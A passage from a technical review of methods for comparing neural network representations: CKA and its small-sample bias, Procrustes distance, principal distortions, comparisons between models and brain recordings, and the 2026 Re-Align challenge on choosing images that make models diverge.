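| 100 | 0.95 |
| 1,000 | 0.67 |
| 10,000 | 0.17 |

The *debiased* estimator leaves out the diagonal and adjusts the centring to match. Its values should average about 0 for unrelated data and can be slightly negative. Murphy and colleagues compared a random matrix with 1,024 rows and 1,024 columns to other random matrices with between 10 and 250,000 columns. Ordinary CKA rose steadily with the number of columns, while the debiased version stayed near 0.

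They then compared two convolutional networks with recordings of brain activity from people looking at photographs. As a control, they shuffled the recordings so that each photograph was paired with the response to a different one. Ordinary CKA hardly changed. For functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, the correct pairing scored only slightly higher than the shuffled one, and for magnetoencephalography, which records magnetic fields, the two pairings scored the same. Debiased CKA was about 0 for all the shuffled data and small but positive for some of the correctly paired MRI data. Only debiased CKA recovered the known match between early visual areas and early network layers.

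The bias complicates any comparison between a divergent set and a larger collection. If two models score 0.7 on 100 selected images and 0.5 on 10,000 ordinary ones, they may still be less alike on the selected images, because even unrelated models would score much higher on the smaller set. Even for real networks, scores can take many images to settle. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), an earlier version of the study of 64 vision models by Ciernik and colleagues, most variants of CKA needed about 10,000 ImageNet photographs, and one that focuses on close neighbours needed 30,000.

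Debiasing does nothing about outliers. Nguyen and colleagues were already using an unbiased estimator when they found the blocks.

### Which measures track what models do

If a score can change while behaviour stays the same, researchers need to know which scores usually change along with behaviour. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) argue in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* that a measure should respond to changes that affect what a model can do and stay largely the same under changes that don't, such as a different random initialisation.

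For the first requirement, they deleted principal components from the last layer of BERT, a language model, starting with the smallest. They then trained a simple classifier on what remained to judge whether sentences were positive or negative. They counted a deletion as detectable if it produced a larger distance than that between two copies of BERT trained from different starting weights. With CKA, a deletion became detectable only when 97 per cent of the components were gone. By then the classifier's accuracy had fallen from 80 to 63 per cent, where guessing would give 50. With Procrustes distance, a deletion became detectable at about 85 per cent of components and 70 per cent accuracy.

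A weighted form of *canonical correlation analysis* (CCA), which finds matching directions in two clouds regardless of their size, crossed it earlier still, at about 55 per cent. But it failed the second requirement, because it gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two copies of BERT than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same copy.

CKA fails here for the same reason it is sensitive to outliers. Its formula multiplies variances, so a single large component can control the score, while small components barely affect it even when they carry useful information. Across a wider set of tests on language and image models, Ding and colleagues found that Procrustes distance did consistently well. But on one group of tests involving unfamiliar data, no measure predicted differences in accuracy better than chance.

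The table below also lists the average correlations with classification behaviour that Bo and colleagues found for vision models across 20 sets of images, using a linear readout from each model.

| Measure | Components deleted from BERT before detection | Correlation with vision models' behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Procrustes distance | about 85% | 0.70 |
| Linear CKA | 97% | 0.66 |
| RSA | not tested | 0.53 |
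| Linear predictivity | not tested | 0.30 |
| CCA (weighted form for BERT) | about 55% | 0.22 |

The similarity measure that works best for one purpose can be mediocre for another. Procrustes distance was very good at separating trained networks from untrained ones, but *soft matching*, which pairs up individual units, was best at separating convolutional networks from transformers. Comparing the networks' behaviour hardly separated those two families. A divergent set that splits models by architecture may therefore reveal a difference in their embeddings that has little effect on their classifications.

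Testing similarity measures against models' behaviour can also mislead, because models can label images differently without differing in their embeddings. *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 24 similarity measures, therefore bases four of its six tests on known differences in how the representations were produced. In one test, some networks learn from data with an artificial clue to the right answer, while others learn from data where that clue is unreliable. A good measure should tell the two groups apart.

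### Scores measured against shuffled images

Debiasing requires a separate correction for each measure, but Gröger and colleagues' shuffled comparisons can be used to correct any measure. They set a threshold that only about 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed, then rescale the real score so that the threshold becomes 0 and a perfect score remains 1. If the threshold is 0.70 and the real score is 0.76, the calibrated score is (0.76 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.2. Any score below the threshold becomes 0.

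They applied this to 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, using 1,024 images and their captions. Before calibration, the correlation between CKA and the language model's performance was 0.86, which looked like strong evidence that better models converge. After calibration it was 0.45. The correlation for Procrustes distance fell from 0.89 to 0.39, even though that measure had done best in the tests of function. The correlation for the overlap between each item's ten nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. In unrelated models, that overlap would average 10/1,023, or about 1 per cent, however wide the layers were. The models' agreement about which items were neighbours did not extend to how far apart those neighbours were.

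Researchers still disagree about how to interpret the correction for width. Bangachev and colleagues doubt that random numbers are a good guide to real embeddings, which are highly structured. They argue that wider layers can represent more features with less interference, which would make models truly more alike. In their data, the directions assigned to features were closer to right angles to each other in wider layers, but the embeddings were not. This challenges the explanation based on random numbers more than it challenges the shuffling, which uses each model's actual embeddings.

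The split between local and global agreement may also be too simple. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) used a different global measure, based on the skeleton of links joining all the items into one network. It gave a shared link more weight if the two items' cosine similarity was similar in both models. After calibration, 196 of the 204 pairings still showed significant global agreement under a strict standard for "similar", and 123 did under a standard ten times stricter.

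Two models can therefore share some large-scale structure even when their CKA is low. *From Plato to Aristotle* proves that, in an extreme case, CKA can be close to 0 even though the distances between images have exactly the same order in both models, so that every image has the same nearest neighbours. This can happen when one model stretches the distances unevenly and the images vary in only a few ways.

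Calibration is of limited use for testing a divergent set. Shuffling shows the score to expect from unrelated models, and two competent vision models will usually score well above that. The random baseline set is needed to show how they would score on ordinary images, because shuffling doesn't measure that.

### What a search for low scores can find

Suppose a researcher searches a large collection for the five photographs that give model D and its copy the lowest CKA. The models differ only on the photograph of the blue sky, so the search will pick that one and four others, and the score can be 0.05. The calculation is correct and the set does divide the models, but only one of the five images causes the low score.

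A search over real networks has many more opportunities of this kind. It could find a photograph that produces a huge embedding in one model and an ordinary one in the other, or a cluster that lies further out in one model than in the other. Either will lower CKA even if the models organise the remaining images in the same way. The network that Davari and colleagues retrained suggests that an optimiser can find such solutions even when nobody intends it to. Optimising for a high score can also produce a misleading result. Bo and colleagues describe work by Cloos and colleagues, who optimised synthetic data to resemble brain activity and found that CKA could be high even when the data did not encode the variables needed for the task.

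Images that are outliers in one model may not be outliers in others either. If a search had used the network in which blue images were dominant, it could have filled the divergent set with blue backgrounds, and the second training run would have had no special response to them.

Nguyen and colleagues removed the images with the largest embeddings and recalculated the score. This helps to separate the two possibilities. Without the sky photograph, CKA between D and its copy returns to 1. Models D and E, which do organise the photographs differently, score only 0.25 whichever of the original four is removed.

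## Small distortions that separate models' local sensitivities

CKA and Procrustes distance compare how models arrange a whole set of images, and a few distant images can determine the result. *Discriminating Image Representations with Principal Distortions* (Feather, Lipshutz and colleagues, 2025) instead compares models at a single photograph. Some faint changes to the photograph's pixels move a model's embedding much further than others, and this pattern of sensitivities is the model's *local geometry* at that photograph. The method finds two faint changes that reveal the largest differences between the local geometries of a group of models.

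### How strongly an embedding responds to a small change

A *distortion* *ε* is a list of small amounts to add to an image's pixel values. If the distortion is tiny, the embedding moves almost in proportion to it, by *Jε*. Here *J* is the *Jacobian*, a table of how fast each unit's value changes with each pixel. The *Fisher information matrix* extends this idea to systems with noisy responses, such as neurons. If a system gives response *r* to image *s* with probability *p*(*r* | *s*), the matrix is

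$$I(s)=\mathbb{E}_{r\sim p(r\mid s)}\!\left[\nabla_s\log p(r\mid s)\;\nabla_s\log p(r\mid s)^{\top}\right]$$

It measures how quickly the probabilities of the responses shift as the pixels change. The *sensitivity* to a distortion is then

$$d(\varepsilon)=\sqrt{\varepsilon^{\top}I(s)\,\varepsilon}$$

The higher this number, the more easily an ideal observer who saw only the responses could tell the distorted image from the original.

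Most vision networks always give the same embedding for the same image, so Feather and colleagues add an assumption that every unit has independent Gaussian noise of the same size, whatever the image. The matrix then reduces to *J*ᵀ*J*, and the sensitivity is the distance that the embedding moves. Rotating the embedding by *Q* changes *J* to *QJ* but leaves the matrix the same, because (*QJ*)ᵀ*QJ* = *J*ᵀ*J*. The method therefore gives the same result for two models whose embeddings differ only by a rotation.

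The noise assumption can affect the result. Zhou, Chun and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing neural models using their perceptual discriminability predictions*, compared two models of colour vision with the same average responses but different noise. The noise grew with the response in the first model and was constant in the second. The first model tended to mispredict which colour changes people find hardest to see among greens and yellows, and the second did so among purples and reds. Feather and colleagues acknowledge that constant Gaussian noise is not typical of the brain. For an artificial network, the noise is only a convention, so the result is best read as describing distances in the embedding.

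### A ratio that cancels overall scale

*Eigen-Distortions of Hierarchical Representations* (Berardino, Ballé and colleagues, 2017) defined *eigen-distortions* as the distortions to which a single model is most and least sensitive. Zhou and colleagues generalised them to two models by finding the distortions that maximise and minimise the ratio of one model's sensitivity to the other's. *Principal distortions* build on this work and extend it to any number of models.

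For each model *n*, take two distortions of equal length and calculate the log ratio of the model's sensitivities to them:

$$R_n=\log\frac{d_n(\varepsilon_1)}{d_n(\varepsilon_2)}$$

It is positive if the model is more sensitive to the first distortion and negative if it is more sensitive to the second. The principal distortions are the pair that makes these ratios vary most across the *N* models:

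$$\max_{\varepsilon_1,\,\varepsilon_2}\;\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(R_n-\bar R\right)^2$$

where *R̄* is the average ratio. Multiplying all of a model's sensitivities by a constant multiplies the top and bottom of its ratio by the same number, which cancels.

For example, suppose we can change a photograph of a tree in two ways, by altering the texture of the bark or the brightness of the sky. In each of three models, the two changes move the embedding in perpendicular directions, by these amounts:

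| Model | Sensitivity to bark | Sensitivity to sky | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 4 | 1 | 1.39 |
| F with every number doubled | 8 | 2 | 1.39 |
| G | 1 | 2 | −0.69 |
| H | 10 | 10 | 0 |

For F, G and H, bark and sky are the principal distortions, and the sum in the objective is 2.24. Other pairs can fail to separate the models at all. If one distortion strengthens the bark texture and brightens the sky by equal amounts, and the other strengthens the texture and darkens the sky by the same amounts, each model is equally sensitive to both, so all three log ratios are 0. Model H has the largest sensitivities, but this doesn't affect its ratio. Zhou and colleagues note that a search for the largest *difference* in sensitivity, rather than the largest ratio, would depend on each model's scale.

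Scaling cancels out of the log ratio only if it multiplies every unit by the same factor. Model C from the earlier example is model A with its day-and-night unit multiplied by four. If one distortion affects only that unit and another affects only the dog-and-car unit, the two models' log ratios differ by log 4, or 1.39. If the noise in the day-and-night unit were also four times as large, this difference would disappear. Whether unequal scaling counts as a difference in sensitivity therefore depends on the assumed noise.

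A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so its Fisher matrix would have nearly 23 billion entries. The program doesn't need to build this matrix, because it only uses the product of the matrix and a distortion, which takes much less computation. It starts with two random distortions and adjusts them step by step to increase the variance, resetting their lengths after each step. Feather and colleagues used 2,500 steps for most of the deep networks.

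### Four models of early vision

Feather and colleagues first compared four models of the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay between the eye and the visual cortex. The full model, LGN, adjusts its responses for local brightness and contrast, and has two channels, one for spots brighter than their surroundings and one for darker spots. The other three models have only one channel. LGG makes both adjustments, LG adjusts only for brightness, and LN makes neither adjustment. Berardino and colleagues had already fitted all four models to people's ratings of distorted photographs.

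The principal distortions of a natural photograph gave the four models very different log ratios, but two random distortions did not. For each model, Feather and colleagues then adjusted the strengths of the two principal distortions until the model was equally sensitive to both. If the model matches human vision, people should find the two equally visible. When the researchers inspected the images themselves, they could see both distortions at the strengths set for LGN and LN. At the strengths set for LG and LGG, one distortion was obvious and the other was invisible.

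This was not an experiment with participants. Lipshutz, Feather and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiating image representations in terms of their local geometry*, a later summary of the method, still list such experiments as future work. The closest evidence comes from the earlier methods. Berardino and colleagues showed 19 people six photographs with eigen-distortions of varying strength and measured how strong each distortion had to be for people to detect it reliably. Of the four models, the full LGN model predicted these thresholds best and LN predicted them worst. This agrees with the inspection about LGN but not about LN. Two distortions test only one ratio, which a poor model can get right by chance.

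The same experiment shows why small distortions can be informative. A generic convolutional network predicted ordinary ratings of distorted photographs slightly better than the LGN model did (correlations of 0.86 and 0.82). But the LGN model was much better at predicting which distortions people would find easy or hard to see.

Zhou and colleagues ran a smaller test of their two-model method. They compared two networks trained to reconstruct handwritten digits, one with a penalty favouring sparse weights and the other with a penalty favouring smooth weights. Two people judged which of two distortions was more noticeable on each of 200 digits. One person's choices favoured the sparse network on 78 per cent of the digits, and the other's did so on 80 per cent.

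*JLD* (2026) reports another small human study, which tested a perceptual distance based on a network's Jacobian. Ten people judged 40 trials chosen because measures of perceptual distance disagreed on them. The new measure matched the majority on 24 of 28 decisions, while DISTS, an existing measure, matched it on 14 of 26. This supports using local sensitivities to model perception, but it does not test principal distortions.

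### Architecture and training in deep networks

The second set of experiments used AlexNet and ResNet50, two convolutional networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Feather and colleagues treated 13 layers, seven from AlexNet and six from ResNet50, as separate models and found principal distortions for 100 photographs from different categories. They then added versions of both networks with different training, which brought the number of layers to 26. One pair was trained on Stylized ImageNet, which keeps each photograph's content but gives it an unrelated texture so that networks learn to rely less on texture. The other pair was adversarially trained.

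| Networks compared | More sensitive to the first distortion | More sensitive to the second distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Standard only | AlexNet (textured areas) | ResNet50 (smooth areas) |
| Standard and Stylized ImageNet | Both AlexNets (textured areas) | Both ResNet50s (smooth areas) |
| Standard and adversarially trained | Both standard networks (unstructured noise) | Both adversarially trained networks (smooth colour changes and shading around edges) |

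The search maximised the layers' variance, so it was bound to find distortions that spread them out. But it didn't use information about which network a layer came from or how that network was trained, so the distortions wouldn't necessarily separate the layers by architecture or training. Early layers usually had smaller log ratios than late ones, so the networks' local geometries differed more in later layers.

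The result also depends on which models are in the group. Standard AlexNet and standard ResNet50 are on opposite sides in the first comparison but on the same side in the third, although neither network changed. The distortions show the largest difference within the group, which can hide smaller ones. Feather and colleagues conclude that adversarial training dramatically changes local geometry, while training on Stylized ImageNet does not. On Stylized ImageNet, the experiment supports only the weaker claim by Lipshutz and colleagues that the changes it causes are small compared with those from architecture.

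Several checks support the contrast between textured and smooth areas. AlexNet's preferred distortion was concentrated in the textured area, whether that area was in the centre of an image or around the edge, and whether the blank area was black or white. When Feather and colleagues blurred the foreground of photographs, AlexNet's distortion became less concentrated there and ResNet50's became more concentrated there. The distortions were harder to interpret on images covered entirely in texture.

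Adding one of these distortions to a photograph also tended to change the label assigned by the network that was more sensitive to it, but not the label assigned by the other network. The distortions had this effect at no more than a twentieth of the strength needed to make them clearly visible in print.

The method also separated two newer networks, the convolutional EfficientNet and a vision transformer, on 72 photographs. The distortion that the transformer was more sensitive to contained a faint grid, which matched the square patches it divides an image into. The grid plausibly links the difference in sensitivity to a known feature of the transformer's design.

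### Beyond one photograph and one group of models

The Jacobian describes only how an embedding responds to infinitely small changes to an image. Szymkowiak, Pałubicki and Adamczewski (2026), in *Beyond Local Linearity*, tested how far its predictions hold by adding random distortions of increasing size. In all the trained networks, the predictions were accurate for small distortions. At larger sizes, the embedding moved further than predicted, and at still larger sizes the excess shrank.

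Adversarial training reduced the predicted squared movement about 2,000-fold, or about 45-fold in distance. A uniform drop would cancel in the log ratio, but the peak of the excess also moved to distortions 10 to 30 times larger, which doesn't cancel. A comparison of standard and adversarially trained networks could therefore hold for tiny distortions but change at sizes that people can see. Szymkowiak and colleagues averaged over random directions, so the range may differ for principal distortions.

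Selection artefacts are a more serious concern, because Feather and colleagues optimised the distortions on the same models they compared. They repeated the AlexNet and ResNet50 comparison with three copies of each network, trained from different starting weights. The distortions separated the two architectures again, so a quirk of one training run is an unlikely explanation. But they used all six copies in the optimisation, so none was held out.

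Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, ran a related test with held-out models. They trained ten ResNet-18 networks and ten small transformers on CIFAR-10. Using half of each group, they searched for smooth warps to which one architecture was more sensitive than the other, on average over all images of a class. They then applied these warps to new images and measured how much the correct category's lead over the others fell in the remaining networks. The two architectures differed by 1.10 on this measure, compared with 0.43 for randomly drawn warps ranked by the same criterion and 0.03 when the researchers shuffled the architecture labels before the search.

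Standard ResNet-18 networks also differed from three kinds of adversarially trained ones, by 0.99 to 1.22. Two of the adversarial methods differed by only −0.01, so the procedure does not separate every pair of groups. These results are good evidence that adversarial training changes local geometry in a way that carries over to new networks. The evidence about architecture is less clear, because the ResNets and transformers were also trained differently. Neither result directly tests Feather and colleagues' distortions, which are specific to each photograph and not limited to smooth warps.

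Two distortions also leave out most of a model's local geometry. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) introduces the *spectral ratio*, a distance between two models that depends only on the largest and smallest ratios of their sensitivities. Principal distortions find the same extremes for two models. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani tested a version of the spectral ratio by matching the eight layers of one small network to those of another, using the 16 directions in which the images varied most. It found the right layer 40 per cent of the time, compared with 12.5 per cent for guessing. A distance that used the sensitivities in all 16 directions found it 83 per cent of the time.

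Differences in local geometry also don't show that models arrange whole sets of images differently. Two networks could place every photograph in a set at the same points, so that CKA is 1, and still respond differently to a faint change in any one photograph. Models can also have the same local geometry but arrange the set differently. When Davari and colleagues moved a whole class of embeddings away from the rest, CKA fell almost to 0. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani prove that a shift of this kind leaves the Jacobian at every image unchanged, provided that the shift is constant in a small neighbourhood of each image. Principal distortions would then show no difference between the original and shifted representations.

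## High- and low-agreement images tested against brain recordings

Tests using principal distortions and Cheung and colleagues' low-agreement photographs share a weakness, because they compare the same models that guided the search for the images. A safer design is to choose the images using one group of systems and test them on another that had no part in the choice. *Universality of representation in biological and artificial neural networks* (Hosseini, Casto and colleagues, 2024) used the human brain as that second system.

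Hosseini and colleagues developed a method for finding sets of images on which models' representations agree to different degrees. They then measured *model-to-brain alignment*, how well a model's representation of a set of images matches people's brain responses to them. Alignment was higher on images where the models agreed than on images where they disagreed. The same was true of language models and sentences. They conclude that models resemble the brain because high-performing networks and brains have converged on the same representations.

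### What the brain adds as a test

The search used no brain recordings to choose the images for each set, so it guarantees that models disagree on the low-agreement set but not that either set has any relation to the brain. The brain is therefore like a held-out model, but a more demanding test because it shares neither the networks' training data nor their design.

The high-agreement set provides the stronger evidence, because models can agree with one another for reasons unrelated to brains. For example, they could all group watermarked photographs together because watermarks were common in their training data, even if people's visual cortex hardly responded to watermarks. Agreement among the models therefore did not guarantee the higher brain alignment found on this set.

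Lower alignment on the low-agreement set is partly a matter of arithmetic, at least for scores such as CKA. Models that differ greatly from one another can't all be close to the same brain. If *N* models have an average CKA of *c* with one another, their average CKA with any other system is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)\,c}{N}}$$

For ten models, this limit is 0.91 when *c* is 0.8 and 0.53 when *c* is 0.2. If the models' scores with the brain are far below both limits, the arithmetic alone doesn't force a drop. The limit also doesn't apply in this form to linear predictivity, which fits a separate mapping from each model to the brain. For instance, Models A and C have a low CKA, but an unpenalised regression would predict the same brain responses equally well from either.

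### Noisier recordings could produce the same drop

Brain recordings vary from one viewing of an image to the next, which limits how well even a perfect model can match them. This limit is called the *noise ceiling*. If a model's distances would correlate at 0.5 with the brain's in noiseless recordings, the expected correlation in practice is 0.5 multiplied by the square root of the recordings' reliability (the correlation between two repeated measurements). If reliability is 0.64 on the high-agreement images and 0.16 on the low-agreement ones, the expected scores are 0.4 and 0.2, so measured alignment halves even though the model is equally like the brain on both sets.

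This could easily happen if the two sets differ in content. Hosseini and colleagues also examined which features distinguish high- from low-agreement images. If one set had more clutter, for instance, people might attend to different parts of each photograph, and their brain responses would vary more. Dividing each score by the noise ceiling for its own set, rather than by a single ceiling for the whole collection, corrects for this. A set of similar images can also lower alignment by leaving less variation for models and brains to share.

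Even if the noise ceilings were equal, the experiment would support the idea of convergence but not fully establish it, because it varies the images and not the models. A direct test of whether convergence causes alignment would need models that had converged to different degrees but were similar in other ways, such as accuracy.

### The same photograph in two different sets

Saha, He and Khosla (2026) object in *Barycentric alignment for instance-level comparison of neural representations* that an image's agreement label depends on the other images in the set. The same image can look highly consistent in one set and highly divergent in another.

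Model D, which separates only dogs from cars, and model E, which separates only day from night, have a CKA of 0 on the original four photographs. On a set of two photographs of dogs by day and two of cars by night, both models place the dogs at 1 and the cars at −1, so their CKA is 1. A photograph of a dog by day can therefore belong to a set with no agreement or to one with perfect agreement, even though its embeddings are the same in both.

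This is a serious problem for any claim about single images, such as that models and brains see a particular photograph alike. It is less of a problem for Hosseini and colleagues' claim about alignment, which can be stated entirely in terms of sets. The models agree with each other and match the brain on one set of images, and do neither on another. But that result may not hold when a researcher takes a few images out of a set and combines them with others.

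Saha and colleagues address this problem by learning a common set of axes from separate images, then scoring each new image by how closely its embeddings match across models. An image's score no longer changes with the other images being tested, though it can still depend on the images used to learn the axes.

Saha and colleagues also applied this score to brains. If models and brains have converged on the same representations, we might expect images that produce similar responses in different people to produce similar embeddings in different models. They used functional MRI recordings from the Natural Scenes Dataset of four people looking at the same 1,000 photographs. They treated each region of visual cortex in each person as a separate model, and scored how well the responses to each held-out photograph agreed.

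The scores from early visual regions correlated strongly with one another, as did those from higher regions, but the correlation between the two groups was much weaker. Neither group's scores closely resembled those from artificial networks, even in the higher regions involved in recognising objects, whose function is closest to what the networks learn to do.

Noise could also explain some of this mismatch. After alignment, the average correlation between people was between 0.15 and 0.28, depending on the region, while for most of the supervised vision models it was above 0.4. Saha and colleagues did not correct the brain figures for noise. The recordings clearly contain usable information, because matching responses across people in the ventral region identified the right photograph 20 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent by chance. But identifying a photograph is easier than measuring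 precisely how closely people's responses to it agree. The strong correlations between neighbouring regions don't rule out noise either, since those regions belong to the same four people, and a lapse of attention could affect several regions at once.

Saha and colleagues also addressed a slightly different question from Hosseini and colleagues, who compared agreement between models with the match between models and brains. Saha and colleagues compared it with agreement between brains. People can agree closely about an image in a way that no model reproduces. Even so, the mismatch is hard to reconcile with a simple version of convergence in which the same images are easy for every visual system to agree on.

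### The dimensions that networks share with the brain

Convergence can also be tested by keeping the images fixed and dividing up the models' representations. Chen and Bonner took the dimensions they had tested across networks and compared them with brain recordings too. Each dimension is a principal component of one layer. They predicted its values on 872 photographs from each of the other networks in the group, and called the median correlation between predicted and actual values its *universality*. They then predicted the same component from the functional MRI responses of each of eight people, and called the average correlation its *brain similarity*.

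| Networks in the group | Dimensions | Correlation of universality with brain similarity | After controlling for component rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 copies with different starting weights | 36,596 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| 19 different architectures | 149,743 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| 9 different training tasks | 43,132 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 20 untrained copies | 9,413 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

High-variance components may be easier to predict from anything, whether another network or a brain, and the last column accounts for this. It explains much of the relation but not all of it, because the correlations for trained networks fall by about 40 to 50 per cent.

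The untrained networks have the highest correlation, so a high correlation alone doesn't show that networks have learned what brains represent. Photographs have statistical regularities that even random filters preserve, and both networks and brains can pick them up. The level of brain similarity in the shared dimensions is stronger evidence. In trained networks, it rises sharply among the most universal dimensions, while in untrained networks it rises slowly and stays much lower.

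The pattern remained the same when Chen and Bonner adjusted brain similarity for the reliability of the recordings across people, so noise is unlikely to explain their result. The adjustment doesn't show how reliable the recordings are on an image set chosen for low agreement, though. *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* reports a similar relation with a different kind of recording. Models with more universal dimensions better predicted activity in macaques' inferior temporal cortex, a region important for recognising objects, with a correlation of 0.74.

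Chen and Bonner could reduce each network to fewer than ten of its most universal dimensions with little effect on its representational similarity to the brain. This result may depend as much on the similarity scores as on the networks. A score such as CKA gives small components little weight, so the discarded dimensions could carry information that both the network and the brain use and still barely affect the score.

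These findings suggest how Hosseini and colleagues' image sets might work. If the photographs in a set differ mainly along dimensions that all the networks share, the models will agree with one another, and if those dimensions are also brain-like, the models will match the brain too. If the photographs differ mainly along dimensions specific to each network, both agreement between models and their match to the brain will fall. The drop would then be a composition effect, but it would still reflect real differences between the models, which the low-agreement set weights more heavily than ordinary photographs do.

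### Whether unshared features matter

A public debate at the Cognitive Computational Neuroscience conference (CCN) in August 2025 addressed what follows if this picture is right. CCN's *Universality and Idiosyncrasy of Perceptual Representations* (2025) describes the "universal representation hypothesis" as the claim that components shared across networks are also shared with humans, while components specific to individual networks are not. Bonner, Hosseini and Cheung defended the hypothesis. Feather, Williams and Golan, whose methods all measure or exploit differences between models, criticised it.

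The second part is a problem for research on divergent images. Neuroscientists often compare networks to find the one that works most like the brain. If everything that distinguishes two networks is absent from the brain, brain data can't show which is more brain-like, and model comparison becomes "futile", as CCN puts it. In *When neural network representations converge*, the neuroscientist van Bree (2024) applies the same reasoning to controversial images. Using people to decide between models assumes that some models have brain-like features that others lack. He reads Chen and Bonner's results as evidence against this assumption, although he allows that a few unshared dimensions might still favour particular models.

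Chen and Bonner found very few dimensions that were brain-like but specific to certain networks. How rare they appear depends partly on the definition of universality, which uses the median of how well the other networks predict a dimension. If a dimension occurs in nine of the 19 architectures, then for any one of those nine, eight of the other 18 networks can predict it well and ten can't, so its median score is low. If it occurred in 11, ten of the other 18 would predict it well and the median would be high. A dimension that convolutional networks share but transformers lack could therefore count as universal or not depending on how many of each are in the group. The use of the median is unlikely to have created the overall pattern, because an earlier version of the study used the average and found much the same thing.

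A bigger limitation is that these comparisons used natural photographs, on which many of the unshared dimensions hardly vary. A dimension that barely varies is difficult to predict from brain recordings even if the brain represents it. Golan and colleagues' controversial digits made such differences between models large, and people's judgements favoured some models over others. This shows that human data can distinguish models where their representations diverge, but the evidence is behavioural and comes from strange synthetic images, so it doesn't show that the unshared features exist in visual cortex.

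More recent recordings from monkeys confirm that networks have many features that brains seem to lack. In a study described in Exame's *A IA pode enxergar o mundo de um jeito diferente do cérebro* (2026), Muzellec and Kar recorded from 288 sites in the inferior temporal cortex of two macaques. The monkeys saw 1,320 images of ten kinds of object, and another 300 in styles such as outlines and drawings. The networks predicted the neural responses fairly well, but the neural responses failed to predict many of the networks' features. Each monkey's responses predicted the other's, so the method can detect a match when there is one. Networks with greater capacity predicted the neural responses better, but their features were harder to predict from those responses.

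SciTechDaily's *Scientists Discover AI Models May Not Think Like the Brain After All* reports that the features that did match the brain were also better at predicting human behaviour. A feature that the recordings can't predict could be specific to one network or shared by many. If it is specific to one network, the result supports the second part of the universal representation hypothesis. If many networks share it, the result contradicts the first part, because the networks would then have converged on something the brain does not represent.

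## One thousand dog photographs in the 2026 Re-Align Challenge

Brain recordings can test an image set on a system that wasn't used to choose it, but they require scanners or electrodes. A competition in early 2026 provided an outside check without that equipment, because entrants chose the images and the organisers calculated the scores. The competition was part of Re-Align, the ICLR workshop on representational alignment, and had two tracks. In the image track, entrants looked for the 1,000 images that would make a large collection of vision models diverge most. In the model track, they looked for the 20 models with the most similar representations. The winning image set showed only dogs and their wild relatives.

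### How the organisers scored the images

Entrants in the image track could choose from ImageNet's validation photographs and from ObjectNet. Their score was 1 minus the average CKA over all pairs of models:

$$\text{score}=1-\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{a<b}\mathrm{CKA}(X_a,X_b)$$

Here *X*ₐ holds model *a*'s embeddings and *N* is the number of models, about 141, which makes 9,870 pairs. A higher score means more divergence. Every entry had the same number of images, so the small-sample bias that debiased CKA removes should be roughly the same across entries.

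Accounts differ on what the organisers held out. The rules describe a "fixed set of held-out images" for both tracks. This fits the model track, where the organisers supplied the images, but it can't be literally true of the other track, where entrants supplied them. The winning team describes the score as the divergence of about 141 models on the submitted images. Re-Align's *Self-Supervised Divergent Embeddings (SSDE) for Divergence-Driven Stimulus Selection*, a report on another entry, refers to a hidden split. The organisers did the scoring, and entrants could download both the list of permitted images and the list of models. None of these accounts shows that the organisers kept any models secret.

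Entrants could also see their score, usually within about 20 minutes, and try again. A team could therefore adjust its images to suit the scoring models without running most of those models. Re-Align received only seven submissions across the two tracks, but these included 90 attempts at the image task and 81 at the model task. On 26 February 2026, the best image set scored 0.5544, the tenth best 0.5177, and the 72nd 0.393.

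### Category averages and what is left over

Re-Align's *Maximizing Representational Divergence via Semantic Restriction*, the winning team's report, begins by splitting each embedding into two parts. The first is the average embedding of the image's category, and the second is the image's deviation from that average. For a photograph of a beagle on a beach, the first part is the average beagle, and the second reflects this dog's pose, the light and the sand. Stacking the two parts over all the images gives *X* = *M* + *W*, and the centred Gram matrix becomes

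$$K=H\left(MM^{\top}+MW^{\top}+WM^{\top}+WW^{\top}\right)H$$

where *H* is the matrix that does the centring. If the images include dogs, cars and furniture, the category averages are far apart and the term *MM*ᵀ dominates. Models that classify well all separate dogs from cars, so they agree about this term and CKA is high. If all the images come from one category, every row of *M* is the same, centring turns it into zeros, and only *WW*ᵀ is left. The team therefore reasoned that a set of varied or bizarre images was the wrong choice, and that images of a single kind would expose more disagreement.

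A small calculation shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that in each model's Gram matrix the category part has a weight of 3 and the within-category part a weight of 1, where the weight is the sum of the squared entries. Suppose also that differences between categories lie at right angles to differences within them, so that the mixed terms *MW*ᵀ and *WM*ᵀ vanish. If two models agree perfectly about the categories but only at 0.4 about the rest, then

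$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{3\times 1+1\times 0.4}{3+1}=0.85$$

Without the category part, CKA is 0.4. The score has fallen by more than half although neither model has changed, so the drop is a composition effect. The table gives the score for other weights, and for two models that agree only half as well within categories.

| Weight of the category part | CKA if within-category agreement is 0.4 | CKA if it is 0.2 |
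|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Categories can dominate CKA without being very far apart. CKA uses the squared entries of a matrix whose entries are already products of two coordinates, so weights grow with the fourth power of distance. If each part varies along a single direction, the weights are 3 and 1 when a typical category average is only about 1.3 times as far from the centre as a typical image is from its own category's average.

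Research on ordinary datasets also suggests that the choice of images changes the level of similarity scores more than their order. In *Wild Comparisons*, Brown, Shapiro and colleagues (2024) found that the similarity of two models changes when the images come from only part of the training distribution, such as a single class. But if model A is more similar to model B than to model C on one reasonable set of images, it usually is on another. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues found a similar consistency among 64 models. They correlated the CKA scores of all model pairs on one dataset with their scores on another, and the average correlation over all pairs of datasets was 0.756. Similarity scores could therefore be low on average for dogs while their order stays much the same.

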